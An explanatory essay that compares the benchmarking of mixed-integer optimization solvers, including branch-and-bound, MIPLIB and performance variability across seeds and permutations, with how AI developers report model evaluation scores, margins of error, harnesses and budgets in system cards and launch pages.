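# Lessons from Optimization Solver Benchmarking for AI Capability Evaluations

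## What is a solver benchmark, and how is it like an AI evaluation?

An optimization solver is a program that takes a planning problem written as mathematics, such as which warehouses to rent or how to roster staff, and searches for the best plan and a proof that no better one exists. A solver benchmark compares several solvers on the same test problems under the same conditions. AI developers and outside testers do something similar when they give language models a set of questions or tasks and publish the share that each model gets right. Solver developers have been making such comparisons for much longer. They ran their first timed comparison in 1953, have shared a public library of test problems since 1992, and have had decades to learn how a table of results can mislead. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on how closely the two kinds of test resemble each other.

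### Linear and mixed-integer programs

Suppose a company must deliver 100 truckloads of goods a week and can ship them from three warehouses.

| Warehouse | Capacity (truckloads a week) | Delivery cost per truckload | Weekly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | €5 | €800 |
| 2 | 60 | €20 | €600 |
| 3 | 40 | €10 | €1,800 |

If the company already rents all three warehouses, it only has to decide how many truckloads (x₁, x₂ and x₃) to send from each. The delivery cost, 5x₁ + 20x₂ + 10x₃, is a weighted sum of the unknowns. The restrictions also use only weighted sums, since the amounts must add up to 100 and none may exceed its warehouse's capacity. An optimization problem of this form is called a linear program. Here the answer is obvious (80 truckloads from warehouse 1 and 20 from warehouse 3, for €600), but solvers also handle linear programs with millions of unknowns, because good general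 methods exist. The best known is the simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a walk from corner to corner along the edges of the region of permitted plans until it reaches an optimal corner.

Now suppose the company has not rented anything yet. Each warehouse needs a yes-or-no decision, y₁, y₂ or y₃, which equals 1 if the company rents it and 0 if not. The cost to minimise becomes

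800y₁ + 600y₂ + 1,800y₃ + 5x₁ + 20x₂ + 10x₃

and the capacity limits become x₁ ≤ 80y₁, x₂ ≤ 60y₂ and x₃ ≤ 40y₃, so that nothing can leave a warehouse the company does not rent. Every expression is still linear, but the y's must be whole numbers while the x's may take any value from zero up. That mixture makes the problem a mixed-integer program, or MIP. In the general form that Lodi and Tramontani (2013), in *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming*, use, a MIP asks for the smallest value of cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b, x ≥ 0, and xⱼ a whole number for every j in some chosen set. The vector c holds the costs, and each row of the matrix A, with its entry in b, is one constraint. A single problem of this kind with all its numbers filled in, like the warehouse problem above, is an instance.

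The whole-number requirement makes the problem much harder. Linear programs can be solved in time that grows polynomially with their size, but MIPs are NP-hard, and no known method is guaranteed to solve them that quickly. With three warehouses, there are only eight combinations of rented and not rented, so someone could work out the cost of each by hand. With a hundred, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one.

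Most modern solvers get around this with branch-and-bound. Sources disagree about who invented it. ZIB (2026), the Zuse Institute Berlin, names Ailsa Land and Alison Harcourt (née Doig), while Huang and colleagues credit a 1957 paper by Markowitz and Manne. The solver first relaxes the whole-number requirement, letting each y lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. In the example, the relaxed plan rents all of warehouse 1 and a third of warehouse 2, for €1,800 a week. The company can't actually rent a third of a warehouse, but relaxing a requirement only adds options, so no real plan can cost less than €1,800. The solver then splits the problem on the fractional variable, y₂, into a branch where the company rents warehouse 2 and a branch where it does not. In the "rent" branch, the relaxed solution happens to have whole-number values for every y. The company rents warehouses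 1 and 2, ships 80 and 20 truckloads, and pays €2,200. In the other branch, the relaxed plan rents warehouse 1 and half of warehouse 3, for €2,300. Any real plan in that branch must cost at least that much, which is more than €2,200, so the solver discards the branch. No branches remain to search, so the bounds prove that the €2,200 plan is optimal.

If the solver had run out of time after the first of the two branches, it would have had a plan costing €2,200 and a guarantee that no plan costs less than €1,800. Runs on hard instances often end this way. To avoid this, solvers delete redundant constraints before starting, add constraints that tighten the relaxation, and use rules of thumb to find decent plans early. They also have to choose which fractional variable to use for each split. These techniques and choices interact, and theory gives little help in predicting which solver will be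 faster on which instance, so people have to run the solvers to find out.

### A benchmark run

Hoffman, Mannos and colleagues reached the same view in *Computational Experience in Solving Linear Programs* (1953). *MIPLIB 2017* (Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues, 2020) describes their experiment as the earliest of its kind. Working at the US National Bureau of Standards, they ran three linear programming methods on SEAC, an early electronic computer. The test problems were six small two-player games, with 5 to 10 strategies per player, rewritten to suit each method. They wrote that many conjectures about the methods "could only be verified by actual trial". When they required four or five correct digits on the larger games, the simplex method took a third or a quarter of the time of the next best method, even though about four fifths of its machine time went to moving numbers to and from magnetic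 tape, which the other methods did not need to do. When one or two correct decimals were enough, the other methods were better. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that any ranking of methods has to specify the problem size, the accuracy required and the computing time allowed.

A present-day benchmark run is a larger version of the same thing. The tester fixes a set of instances, a machine and a time limit, gives every solver every instance, and records whether the solver finished and after how many seconds. Mittelmann's *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a talk from 2019 that its author extended in March 2026, contains the following results on 240 instances, here for four of the five solvers in the run:

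| Solver | Mean time (seconds) | Relative to the fastest | Solved, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT 8.0.3 | 101 | 1 | 219 |
| OptVerse 2.0.1 | 173 | 1.72 | 210 |
| HiGHS 1.13.0 | 743 | 7.36 | 162 |
| SCIP 10.0 | 1,003 | 9.93 | 136 |

Mittelmann lists the test conditions with the previous run of the same benchmark: a 12-core desktop processor with 128 GB of memory, a limit of 7,200 seconds per instance, and a random reordering of each instance's rows and columns. The run in the table used a new random reordering.

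For example, COPT solved 219 of the 240 instances and HiGHS solved 162. The times are shifted geometric means, a kind of average that keeps a few very long or very short runs from dominating, and by that average COPT was about seven times as fast. A solver that is faster on average may still be slower on a particular instance. When Gleixner and colleagues collected timings from eight solvers, each was the fastest on at least one instance. Nobody knows how long HiGHS would have needed for the 78 instances it left unsolved, and Mittelmann doesn't explain in his slides how such cases enter the average. The mean time is therefore hard to interpret without the number of instances solved.

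### Who makes the solvers and who tests them

Cardinal Operations, a Chinese company, launched COPT in 2019, and Huawei develops OptVerse. The older commercial solvers are IBM's CPLEX, FICO's Xpress, and Gurobi, from the company of the same name. SCIP and HiGHS are open source, and academic developers at the Zuse Institute Berlin first released SCIP in 2005. Speed is a selling point for commercial solvers, and Mittelmann notes that both commercial and open-source developers use the benchmark results for advertising.

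The instances in the table come from MIPLIB, the standard public library of mixed-integer programs. Robert Bixby and two colleagues created it in 1992 to give researchers a shared set of challenging problems from real applications. Bixby had earlier written CPLEX and went on to co-found Gurobi, so the people building solvers and the people building tests overlapped from the start. Solver developers now have an official role in the library, and the 21-person committee that steered its sixth edition, MIPLIB 2017, included representatives of nine solver development teams. With the help of a computerised selection procedure, the committee reduced 5,721 submitted instances to a collection of 1,065 and a smaller benchmark set of 240. According to MIPLIB's website, the benchmark set holds only instances that at least one solver of the time could solve. The set measures general-purpose performance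 over a wide range of problems, and Gleixner and colleagues do not consider the average a suitable basis for choosing a solver for one particular application.

MIPLIB supplies test problems, and the best-known comparisons on them come from Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University. Around 1996 Mittelmann and Peter Spellucci started an online guide to optimization software, and soon added benchmarks to it, at first without any commercial solvers. The web page *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* now lists some twenty benchmarks for different classes of problem, with links to the log files of the runs. IBM, FICO and Gurobi no longer take part. For Mittelmann's session at the 2026 meeting of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) updated a newer benchmark that measures how quickly solvers find good solutions, whether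 or not they prove them optimal. GAMS is a software company whose product lets users write an optimization problem once and pass it to different solvers.

### The parts of an AI evaluation

AI evaluations have much the same parts as solver benchmarks, but AI developers use different names for them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at it, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. For example, one task in Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark on which a model works by typing commands into a computer, is to train a small text classifier on a folder of Yelp reviews. The finished file must be smaller than 150 MB and must classify at least 62% of a hidden set of reviews correctly. The grader is a set of automated tests. In its published results, *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the outside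 testing company Vals AI gives a model credit for a task only if it passes every test. Programs cannot grade everything, so the grader for a research summary or a conversation with a customer may be a second language model with a list of criteria, or a human expert.

A solver can read an instance from a file and start work, but a language model needs other software, called a harness, to pass on the task, carry out the commands it writes, return the output, and stop it at some point. Anthropic says that a test of an agent is a test of "the harness and the model working together". The same model can get very different scores with different harnesses. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1, OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI, and 78.2% with Terminus 2, the harness that the benchmark's developers provide. Vals AI ran the same model on the same version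 of the benchmark but got the opposite order, with 57.3% for Codex and 76.4% for Terminus 2. Neither table lists the model's effort setting or the version of Codex, and either could explain the reversal.

The other thing to fix is the budget, meaning the time, tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), attempts or money that the system may use on a task. A careful description of an AI run gives much the same kinds of details as a solver benchmark. For its Terminal-Bench runs, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on agents for long assignments, gives the model (qwen3.7-plus), the version number of the agent software, and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It also states that the runs kept the benchmark's processor and memory limits, that each trial had five hours, and that each score averages three trials per task. Hardware limits can affect AI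 results too. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench developers recalibrated the time, processor and memory allowed for the tasks, and reported fewer timeouts and less measurement noise as a result.

In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Snorkel AI, a company that supports the benchmark, reports that Opus 5.5 resolved 64.8% (±3.1) of that version's 66 tasks using Claude Code at "max" effort. The margin reflects variation between runs. The whole evaluation used 8.0 billion tokens and cost $4.7k.

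This line has most of the same parts as Mittelmann's line for COPT, but their order of importance differs. Solver tables lead with time because a solver that runs to the end has, barring bugs, a proven answer, and the remaining question is how long it took. A language model can finish quickly and be wrong, so AI tables lead with the share of tasks that passed the grader. Cost comes second or is left out (the Snorkel AI table gives no cost for one of its 23 entries). The parts correspond as follows.

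| Solver benchmark | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Instance | Task |
| Solver, with its version and settings | Model, with its harness and effort setting |
| Time limit on fixed hardware | Budget of time, tokens, attempts or money |
| Proof of optimality | Grader's verdict |
| Number of instances solved | Score |
| Run time | Cost in money, tokens or time |

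## What do frontier AI developers report, and what do they leave out?

Developers publish the test results for a new AI model in two main places. One is the launch post or product page, which presents the model to customers, often with a table comparing it with rival models. The other is the system card, a longer document on the model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages, about forty of them on general capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The two kinds of document differ a good deal in how much detail they give about a score.

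### The same benchmark in two documents

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Several benchmarks appear both in Fable 5.1's system card and on Fable 5.2's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. One of them, Terminal-Bench-Science, applies Terminal-Bench's format to 70 tasks from scientific research. Another, Chartography, has 100 tasks on reading specialised charts, such as contour maps and candlestick charts.

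| | Terminal-Bench-Science, system card for 5.1 | Terminal-Bench-Science, product page for 5.2 | Chartography (no tools), system card for 5.1 | Chartography (no tools), product page for 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the new model | 52.6% | 74.6% | 42.6% | 73.4% |
| Number of runs | 10 per task | Not given | 5 | Not given |
| Margin of error | Standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points | Not given | 95% confidence interval | Not given |
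| Harness | Claude Code | Not given | None needed | None needed |
| Effort setting | Maximum | Highest available | Maximum | Highest available |
| Tasks used | All 70 | Not given | 100 | Not given |
| Origin of rivals' scores | Public leaderboard | Not given | Surge AI, which made the benchmark | Not given |

Standard errors matter for the product page's table because it is meant to show that one model is better than another and some of the gaps are small, though a customer comparing prices may not care about them. The page refers readers to Fable 5.2's system card for the methodology. On Chartography, Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 72.5%. The same row lists Fable 5.1 at 44.8%, but that model's system card gives 42.6%. Anthropic's figure for an unchanged model moved by 2.2 points in two months, more than twice Fable 5.2's lead over Gemini. New runs or a change in the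 settings or grading could explain the shift, which the page doesn't mention.

The gap on Terminal-Bench-Science is larger, with 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 68.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The standard error in the older system card gives some idea of whether chance could produce a gap this size. (A standard error estimates how far a score would typically stray if someone repeated the test.) If both new scores have a standard error of about 4 points and the errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 5.7 points, only slightly less than the 6.5-point lead. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models attempted the same tasks and a hard task tends to lower both scores. Calculating it would require both models' results on each task.

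Eight days after Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and announced a new high on the same benchmark. The score was 9 points above GPT-6 Astra's, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Anthropic's page lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%, so the new score would be about 77%. That is two and a half points above Fable 5.2, or less than two tasks on a 70-task benchmark.

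The level of detail varies even within one system card. Anthropic averaged five trials by default for Fable 5.1. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, it ran each of the 66 tasks 15 times, for 990 runs in all, and reported a standard error of between 1.6 and 2 points. It also compared its own results for two older models with those on the public leaderboard: 52.3% against 51.8% for Opus 5, and 42.0% against 44.5% for Fable 5. Few solver developers could object to how it reported these results. For SWE-bench Pro, a test on real software repositories, Anthropic gives an average over five trials without a margin of error. Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% and Fable 5 scored 80%, but readers can't tell from the card whether the newer model is better at these tasks or had slightly luckier runs.

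### Rivals' scores

Mittelmann runs every solver on the same machine with the same instances. AI developers seldom test competitors' models under the same conditions as their own. Anthropic writes in the system card that figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the card compares Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI. This is arguably fair, since customers would use the models that way, but it makes the result harder to attribute to the model. In the two published comparisons of harnesses for GPT-5.5, on an earlier version of the benchmark, scores differed by 5 and 19 points between harnesses. Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is 18.5 points. Anthropic found that the harness has less influence in version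 4.0, so it is unlikely to explain most of the lead, but only running both models in the same harness would show how much it explains.

Developers sometimes compare models that were tested on different tasks. BenchCAD asks a model to write code for a machine part from pictures of it. Anthropic tested its own models on a random 1,000 of the 17,900 files and took GPT-5.6 Sol's score from OpenAI, which had used all of them. This probably did little harm, because Anthropic had previously found that scores on the subset stayed within 0.01 of those on the full set, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Fable 5.2 page has a more serious problem. The table gives Mythos 5.2 a score of 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber 61%, but according to a footnote, each lab's scores come from "unique tasks". The 15-point difference may reflect the models or the tasks, and readers can't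 separate the two from the table.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra shows the same problem in a milder form. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its model scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and noted that Fable's leaderboard result leaves out nine tasks. Readers therefore know about the mismatch, but they can't tell which model it favours.

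Anthropic did better with RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. In the launch post, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic compares Fable 5.2 with other frontier models "run on the same harness", which is closer to what a solver tester would do.

### Which model, and how much time and money

The nine missing tasks are related to a complication that solver benchmarks don't have, which is that a score for Fable can combine answers from two models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When the safeguards flag a request, a less capable model often answers instead. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

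This caused problems for outside testers of Fable 5, the first Fable model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate it, and that professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the top model or a lesser one. Anthropic now gives some figures on the mixing. When it tested teams of Fable 5.1 agents on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, another model completed at least one turn in 72% of runs, but less than 1% of all turns. Anthropic advises readers to use those scores only to compare one team arrangement with another.

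Budgets also differ from entry to entry. For its main ProgramBench result, Anthropic kept the benchmark's usual harness but removed the six-hour time limit. It also excluded 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored too low on their hidden tests. Anthropic discloses both changes, and both are defensible, but Fable 5.1's 87.6% is therefore not comparable to scores from runs under the original rules.

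Launch documents have become more informative about cost and time. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The model's predecessor had scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The times come from simulations. Anthropic's system card plots score against cost for several benchmarks. On the coding benchmark CursorBench, for example, Fable 5.1 at medium effort scored 68.0% for $3.53 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 67.2% for $5.69.

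The benchmark table on the Fable 5.2 page has no such figures, and they would matter there. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, ranks the model first of 74 on the tester's intelligence index. It also reports that an average task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54, the most of the 73 models with a cost figure. The page's label, "Max, Default Fallback", shows the effort setting and that the safeguards could hand a request to another model. A developer's table could include the same information in two extra columns.

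### Audits and reporting standards

Two larger reviews suggest that missing error bars are common in the field. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) checked 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most did not report the statistical significance of their results and were not easy to replicate. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models. Both reviews covered research papers that introduce benchmarks, so their percentages don't apply directly to system cards. But it is less surprising that developers omit error bars when benchmark papers often omit them too.

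Several bodies have written down what a good report should contain. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in developers' model reports. Under STREAM, developers should explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and graded it, which model version they tested and with what safeguards, and how they tried to get the best performance out of the model. They should also report the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, a comparison with human or other baseline performance, and how the results affected their conclusions. The standard comes with a three-page template.

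The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was called the National Bureau of Standards when it hosted the 1953 experiment, has published more general advice on benchmarks. Its January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, advises testers to decide what they want to measure before picking a benchmark that measures it. They should also quantify the uncertainty of their results, share the details of the evaluation, and make no claims beyond what the test supports.

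A second NIST document from 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the specific questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions that the benchmark samples. A single percentage can stand for either, but the second is harder to estimate because the sample could have turned out differently. On Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, Anthropic found that a given model solves two thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Repeating such tasks mostly gives the same result, so most of the uncertainty about how good the model is at scientific work in general comes from the fact that the benchmark has only 70 tasks, and more runs would do little to reduce it.

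The Terminal-Bench-Science entry in the Fable 5.1 system card would meet most of the technical criteria in these documents, because it includes the number of runs, the standard error, the harness, the effort setting and a comment on where the uncertainty comes from. The Fable 5.2 product page on its own would meet few of them. But STREAM applies only to chemical and biological tests, the NIST documents are voluntary, and advice on how to report a result doesn't determine which results a developer publishes.

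### Five weaknesses

Five weaknesses in AI evaluation reports have close counterparts in the history of solver benchmarking.

1. Developers often leave out run-to-run variation. A model can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, so a score without a number of runs and a margin is hard to compare with another. Anthropic gives both for the two Terminal-Bench tests in its system card, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* prints a margin beside most of the model's scores, the largest of those near the top of the page being ±5.43 points. A margin also needs an explanation. One score on the same page is 63.33% with a margin of ±0.00. That can't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because a model that passes some and fails others would do better or worse on a different selection.

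2. Test sets contain errors or become too easy. In its post on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, and describes the model as saturating all of them. Such scores are impressive, but the next model can't do visibly better. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model can do. Errors are a separate problem. Before using CritPt, a set of 71 physics problems, Anthropic had experts correct the statements of 31 of them. It deserves credit for reporting this and for putting "Corrected" in the name, so that nobody mistakes the result for a score on the original.

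3. Developers average results without explaining why they chose that average. In OSWorld 2.0, each task has several checkpoints. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% if it gets partial credit for the checkpoints it reached, and 41.7% if only tasks with every checkpoint count. Someone who wants to leave a computer task to the model and walk away should look at the lower number. Anthropic's system card has both, but the Fable 5.2 page has only the partial score, for a later version of the test. The choice can also reverse a ranking. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders mark the work against a list of criteria. By Elo, a rating calculated from head-to-head comparisons, Opus 5.5 is ahead by 1800 to 1785. The page shows both results, which is the right thing to do when there is no obvious reason to prefer one.

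4. A system may do better on the known test problems than on new ones like them. It may have seen the answers in training, or its developer may have chosen settings that suit the test. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1's training data may overlap with the June 2026 research abstracts from which the makers of ArXivMath drew their problems, and that it has not checked. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, it did check. *Section 6*, a summary of that model's system card, describes how Anthropic filtered out SWE-bench tasks that the model might have memorised. The model kept its lead however strict the filter was. A commentator's analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, still lists possible memorisation as a concern for the model's strongest result, on SWE-bench Pro. Settings are harder to police. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Anthropic's headline score for Fable 5.1 is from medium effort, where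 the model did best, and picking the best of several settings after the fact favours lucky ones. On the other hand, Anthropic charted the scores at every effort level. It also found that an instruction to be brief reduced one kind of failure, and reported the scores without it.

5. Companies report on their own products. Anthropic ran most of Fable 5.1's evaluations itself, and for its assessment of the model's ability to do AI research, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. The capabilities chapter of the system card covers about three dozen. Some of the 212 may appear in other chapters and some may be too minor to print, but readers can't see how the company made the selection. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before publication, though METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement. Some results in the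 card do come from outside. Cursor measured all the scores and costs on CursorBench, and the benchmark company Proximal ran every model on FrontierSWE v2, a set of very long engineering tasks, in its own harness with five trials per task.

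## Why does the same system give different results on the same problem?

A well-known example is 10teams, a MIPLIB instance about scheduling sports matches. Emilie Danna reported in 2008, as Lodi and Tramontani recount, that CPLEX 11 solved it on a Linux computer without splitting it into subproblems. On a computer running AIX, exactly the same code needed 1,426 branch-and-bound subproblems, called nodes, and 122,948 simplex steps instead of 2,731. *When Solvers Get Moody* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) gives the run times as 0.41 seconds on Linux and 41.39 seconds on AIX.

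Researchers use the term "performance variability" for differences in results caused by changes that should not matter, such as using another computer, another random seed or another order of the same constraints. Most solvers can run deterministically, meaning that the same input, settings and machine produce exactly the same run, so a tester sees the variability only after changing something. Language models can give different results even when the tester changes nothing.

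### How a tie changes a solver's search

A solver makes thousands of choices during a run, such as which fractional variable to split on next. It scores each candidate and picks the one with the highest score. The article *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues) names imperfect tie-breaking as one root cause of variability. Several candidates often have the same score, and if further criteria don't separate them, the solver falls back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first one in the list. Reordering the variables in the file can put a different candidate first, and the solver then picks that one instead.

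Rounding can create or remove ties. Solvers store numbers to about 16 significant digits, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two candidates with the same true score may therefore get different calculated scores. The compiler, which translates the solver's code for a particular machine, may also reorder the additions, which may help explain why CPLEX behaved differently on Linux and AIX.

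A difference in the sixteenth digit can add hours to a run if it changes an early choice, because that choice affects everything after it. Splitting on a different variable produces different subproblems, whose relaxations have different solutions. The solver uses those solutions to derive extra constraints and as starting points for its rules of thumb for finding decent plans, so these change too. If it happens to find a good plan early, it can discard many branches that it would otherwise search.

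The search can also diverge before the first split, because the first relaxation may have several equally good solutions. Suppose warehouse 3 in the earlier example costs €800 a week to rent instead of €1,800. The relaxed plan can use all of warehouse 1 and a third of warehouse 2, or all of warehouse 1 and half of warehouse 3. Both plans cost €1,800, the lowest possible. The simplex method stops at whichever it reaches first, which depends on the order of the variables and on rounding. The solver then splits on y₂ if it has the first plan and on y₃ if it has the second. On a large instance, one of these starting points may lead to a much smaller search than the other.

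Lodi and Tramontani doubt that theory will ever show which of several equally good solutions a solver should choose, because the best choice depends on what the solver does with the solution next. Better scores would prevent some ties, but calculating them takes time in every run, and greater predictability alone does not justify making a general-purpose solver slower overall.

### How much run times vary

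Koch and colleagues summarise the variability of an instance in one number, the variability score. It is the standard deviation of the run times divided by their mean:

VS = (1/t̄) · √[ (1/n) · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² ]

Here t₁ to tₙ are the run times under n random reorderings (permutations) of the instance's rows and columns, and t̄ is their mean. For example, three runs of 10 seconds and one of 70 have a mean of 25 seconds and a standard deviation of about 26, so the score is 1.04. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean lets us compare a one-minute instance with a one-hour instance.

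Koch and colleagues ran SCIP on 67 instances under 100 permutations each. On the least variable instance, the slowest run took 1.29 times as long as the fastest. On the most variable, tanglegram2, the slowest run took nearly two hours and the fastest a few seconds, a ratio of 915. The variability scores ranged from 0.05 to 2.23, and some would have been higher without the ten-hour limit on each run. On enlight13, the ten fastest runs took less than three minutes each, while nearly a fifth of the runs timed out.

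The worst permutations also add more time than the best ones save. With each instance in its original order, the 67 instances took 45.1 hours in total. They would have taken 25.5 hours with the best permutation of each and about 172 hours with the worst.

The commercial solvers vary too. Berthold (2019), a solver developer at FICO, reports that across ten permutations, Xpress's run times varied by more than a factor of 2 on 118 of 240 instances, and by more than a factor of 10 on 30. In the most extreme case, Xpress either finished in 0.02 seconds or timed out. Yet over the whole test set, the best and worst permutations differed by only 4%, because lucky and unlucky runs on different instances mostly cancelled out.

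Changing the seed has similar effects. Lodi and Tramontani cite a test in which Mittelmann ran Gurobi and CPLEX on 87 instances with the default seed and five others. Taking the fastest of the five for each instance reduced Gurobi's mean time from 43.7 to 30.1 seconds and CPLEX's from 50.6 to 29.9. Lodi and Tramontani conclude that variability comes with the branch-and-bound approach and is largely independent of the solver.

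A solver can also solve a similar number of instances with each seed without solving the same ones. In *Mixed-integer programming formulations for the quadratic bin packing problem* (2026), Gurobi solved between 385 and 390 instances with each of five seeds. It solved 400 instances with at least one seed but only 376 with all five, so whether it solved the other 24 depended on the seed.

### Recent attempts to measure, predict and reduce variability

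*When Solvers Get Moody* (October 2026) covers far more instances than the 2010 experiment. Adegbindin and colleagues ran SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 MIPLIB instances, using a new seed and permutation each time and a four-hour limit. The old score is hard to interpret when runs time out, so the paper's new score combines the spread of four quantities: run time (weighted 0.65), simplex steps (0.20), nodes (0.10), and the remaining gap between the best plan and the proven bound (0.05). It also gives less weight to extreme runs.

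Results were fairly steady on most instances but varied a great deal on a minority, including some small ones that were usually solved quickly. On one of these, most runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 timed out. Another instance, neos-5045105-creuse, was still listed as unsolved in MIPLIB. Two of the 100 runs solved it, one in 123 seconds and the other in almost three hours. Someone who tried a single seed would very probably have concluded that SCIP couldn't solve it.

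Adegbindin and colleagues also trained a model to predict an instance's variability from its structure and the first stages of the solver's work. On instances set aside for testing, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.65. The strongest predictors were signs that the first relaxation has many equally good solutions. Koch and colleagues had described such a link as an open question. Repeated cost figures, which make ties more likely, were also associated with higher variability. This is only a correlation, but it fits the mechanism well. But the instance doesn't fully determine its variability. On 388 instances that Adegbindin and colleagues also ran with Gurobi, the two solvers' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.40, even though the weights had been chosen to limit disagreement between the solvers.

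In a second October paper, *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering*, Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender (2026) tested the mechanism more directly by making SCIP choose deliberately among the equally good first solutions. On a 13-variable instance they built for the test, this reduced the largest search over 1,000 seeds from 20 nodes to 8. It was much less effective on 130 MIPLIB instances with up to 50 seeds each. Choosing one solution left the median variability practically unchanged (0.215 against 0.213). Running the five most promising solutions in parallel raised the share of solved runs from 58.4% to 59.9%. It also lowered variability by 9% at the median on the 68 instances that SCIP already solved reliably, but did not reduce it significantly over all 130. The parallel version used six processors, while ordinary SCIP used one. The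 130-instance test also did not compare it with five ordinary seeds run in parallel, so the benefit may come from making five attempts rather than from choosing the solutions well.

When run times vary, running a solver twice in parallel can use less computing time than running it once. Suppose a solver finishes in 1 minute nine times out of ten and in 100 minutes otherwise, or 10.9 minutes on average. Two independent runs, both stopped as soon as one finishes, take 1.99 minutes on average and use 3.98 processor-minutes in total. *To Race or Not to Race?* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender, 2026) gives the general condition. If μ is the mean run time and G is the average absolute difference between two run times divided by 2μ, the faster of two runs takes μ(1 − G) on average. Two runs use less total computing time than one, on average, whenever G is above one half.

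Few instances vary enough between seeds to make running several seeds worthwhile. Using records of 101,615 SCIP runs, Adegbindin and colleagues calculated that using four seeds instead of one would raise the share of instances solved within four hours from 43.0% to 45.7%, for almost four times the computing. On the 113 instances that some seeds solved and others didn't, the share would rise from 47.5% to 70.7%. In a live test on 130 instances, SCIP solved 73 with one seed, 73 with four, and 77 with a rule that added three seeds only if the first relaxation had many equally good solutions. Starting all four seeds at once should do at least as well as starting three of them later, so the rule's lead of four instances is probably noise or an effect of the machines.

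### Random sampling in language models

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This randomness is deliberate, unlike the randomness in how a solver breaks ties. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token.

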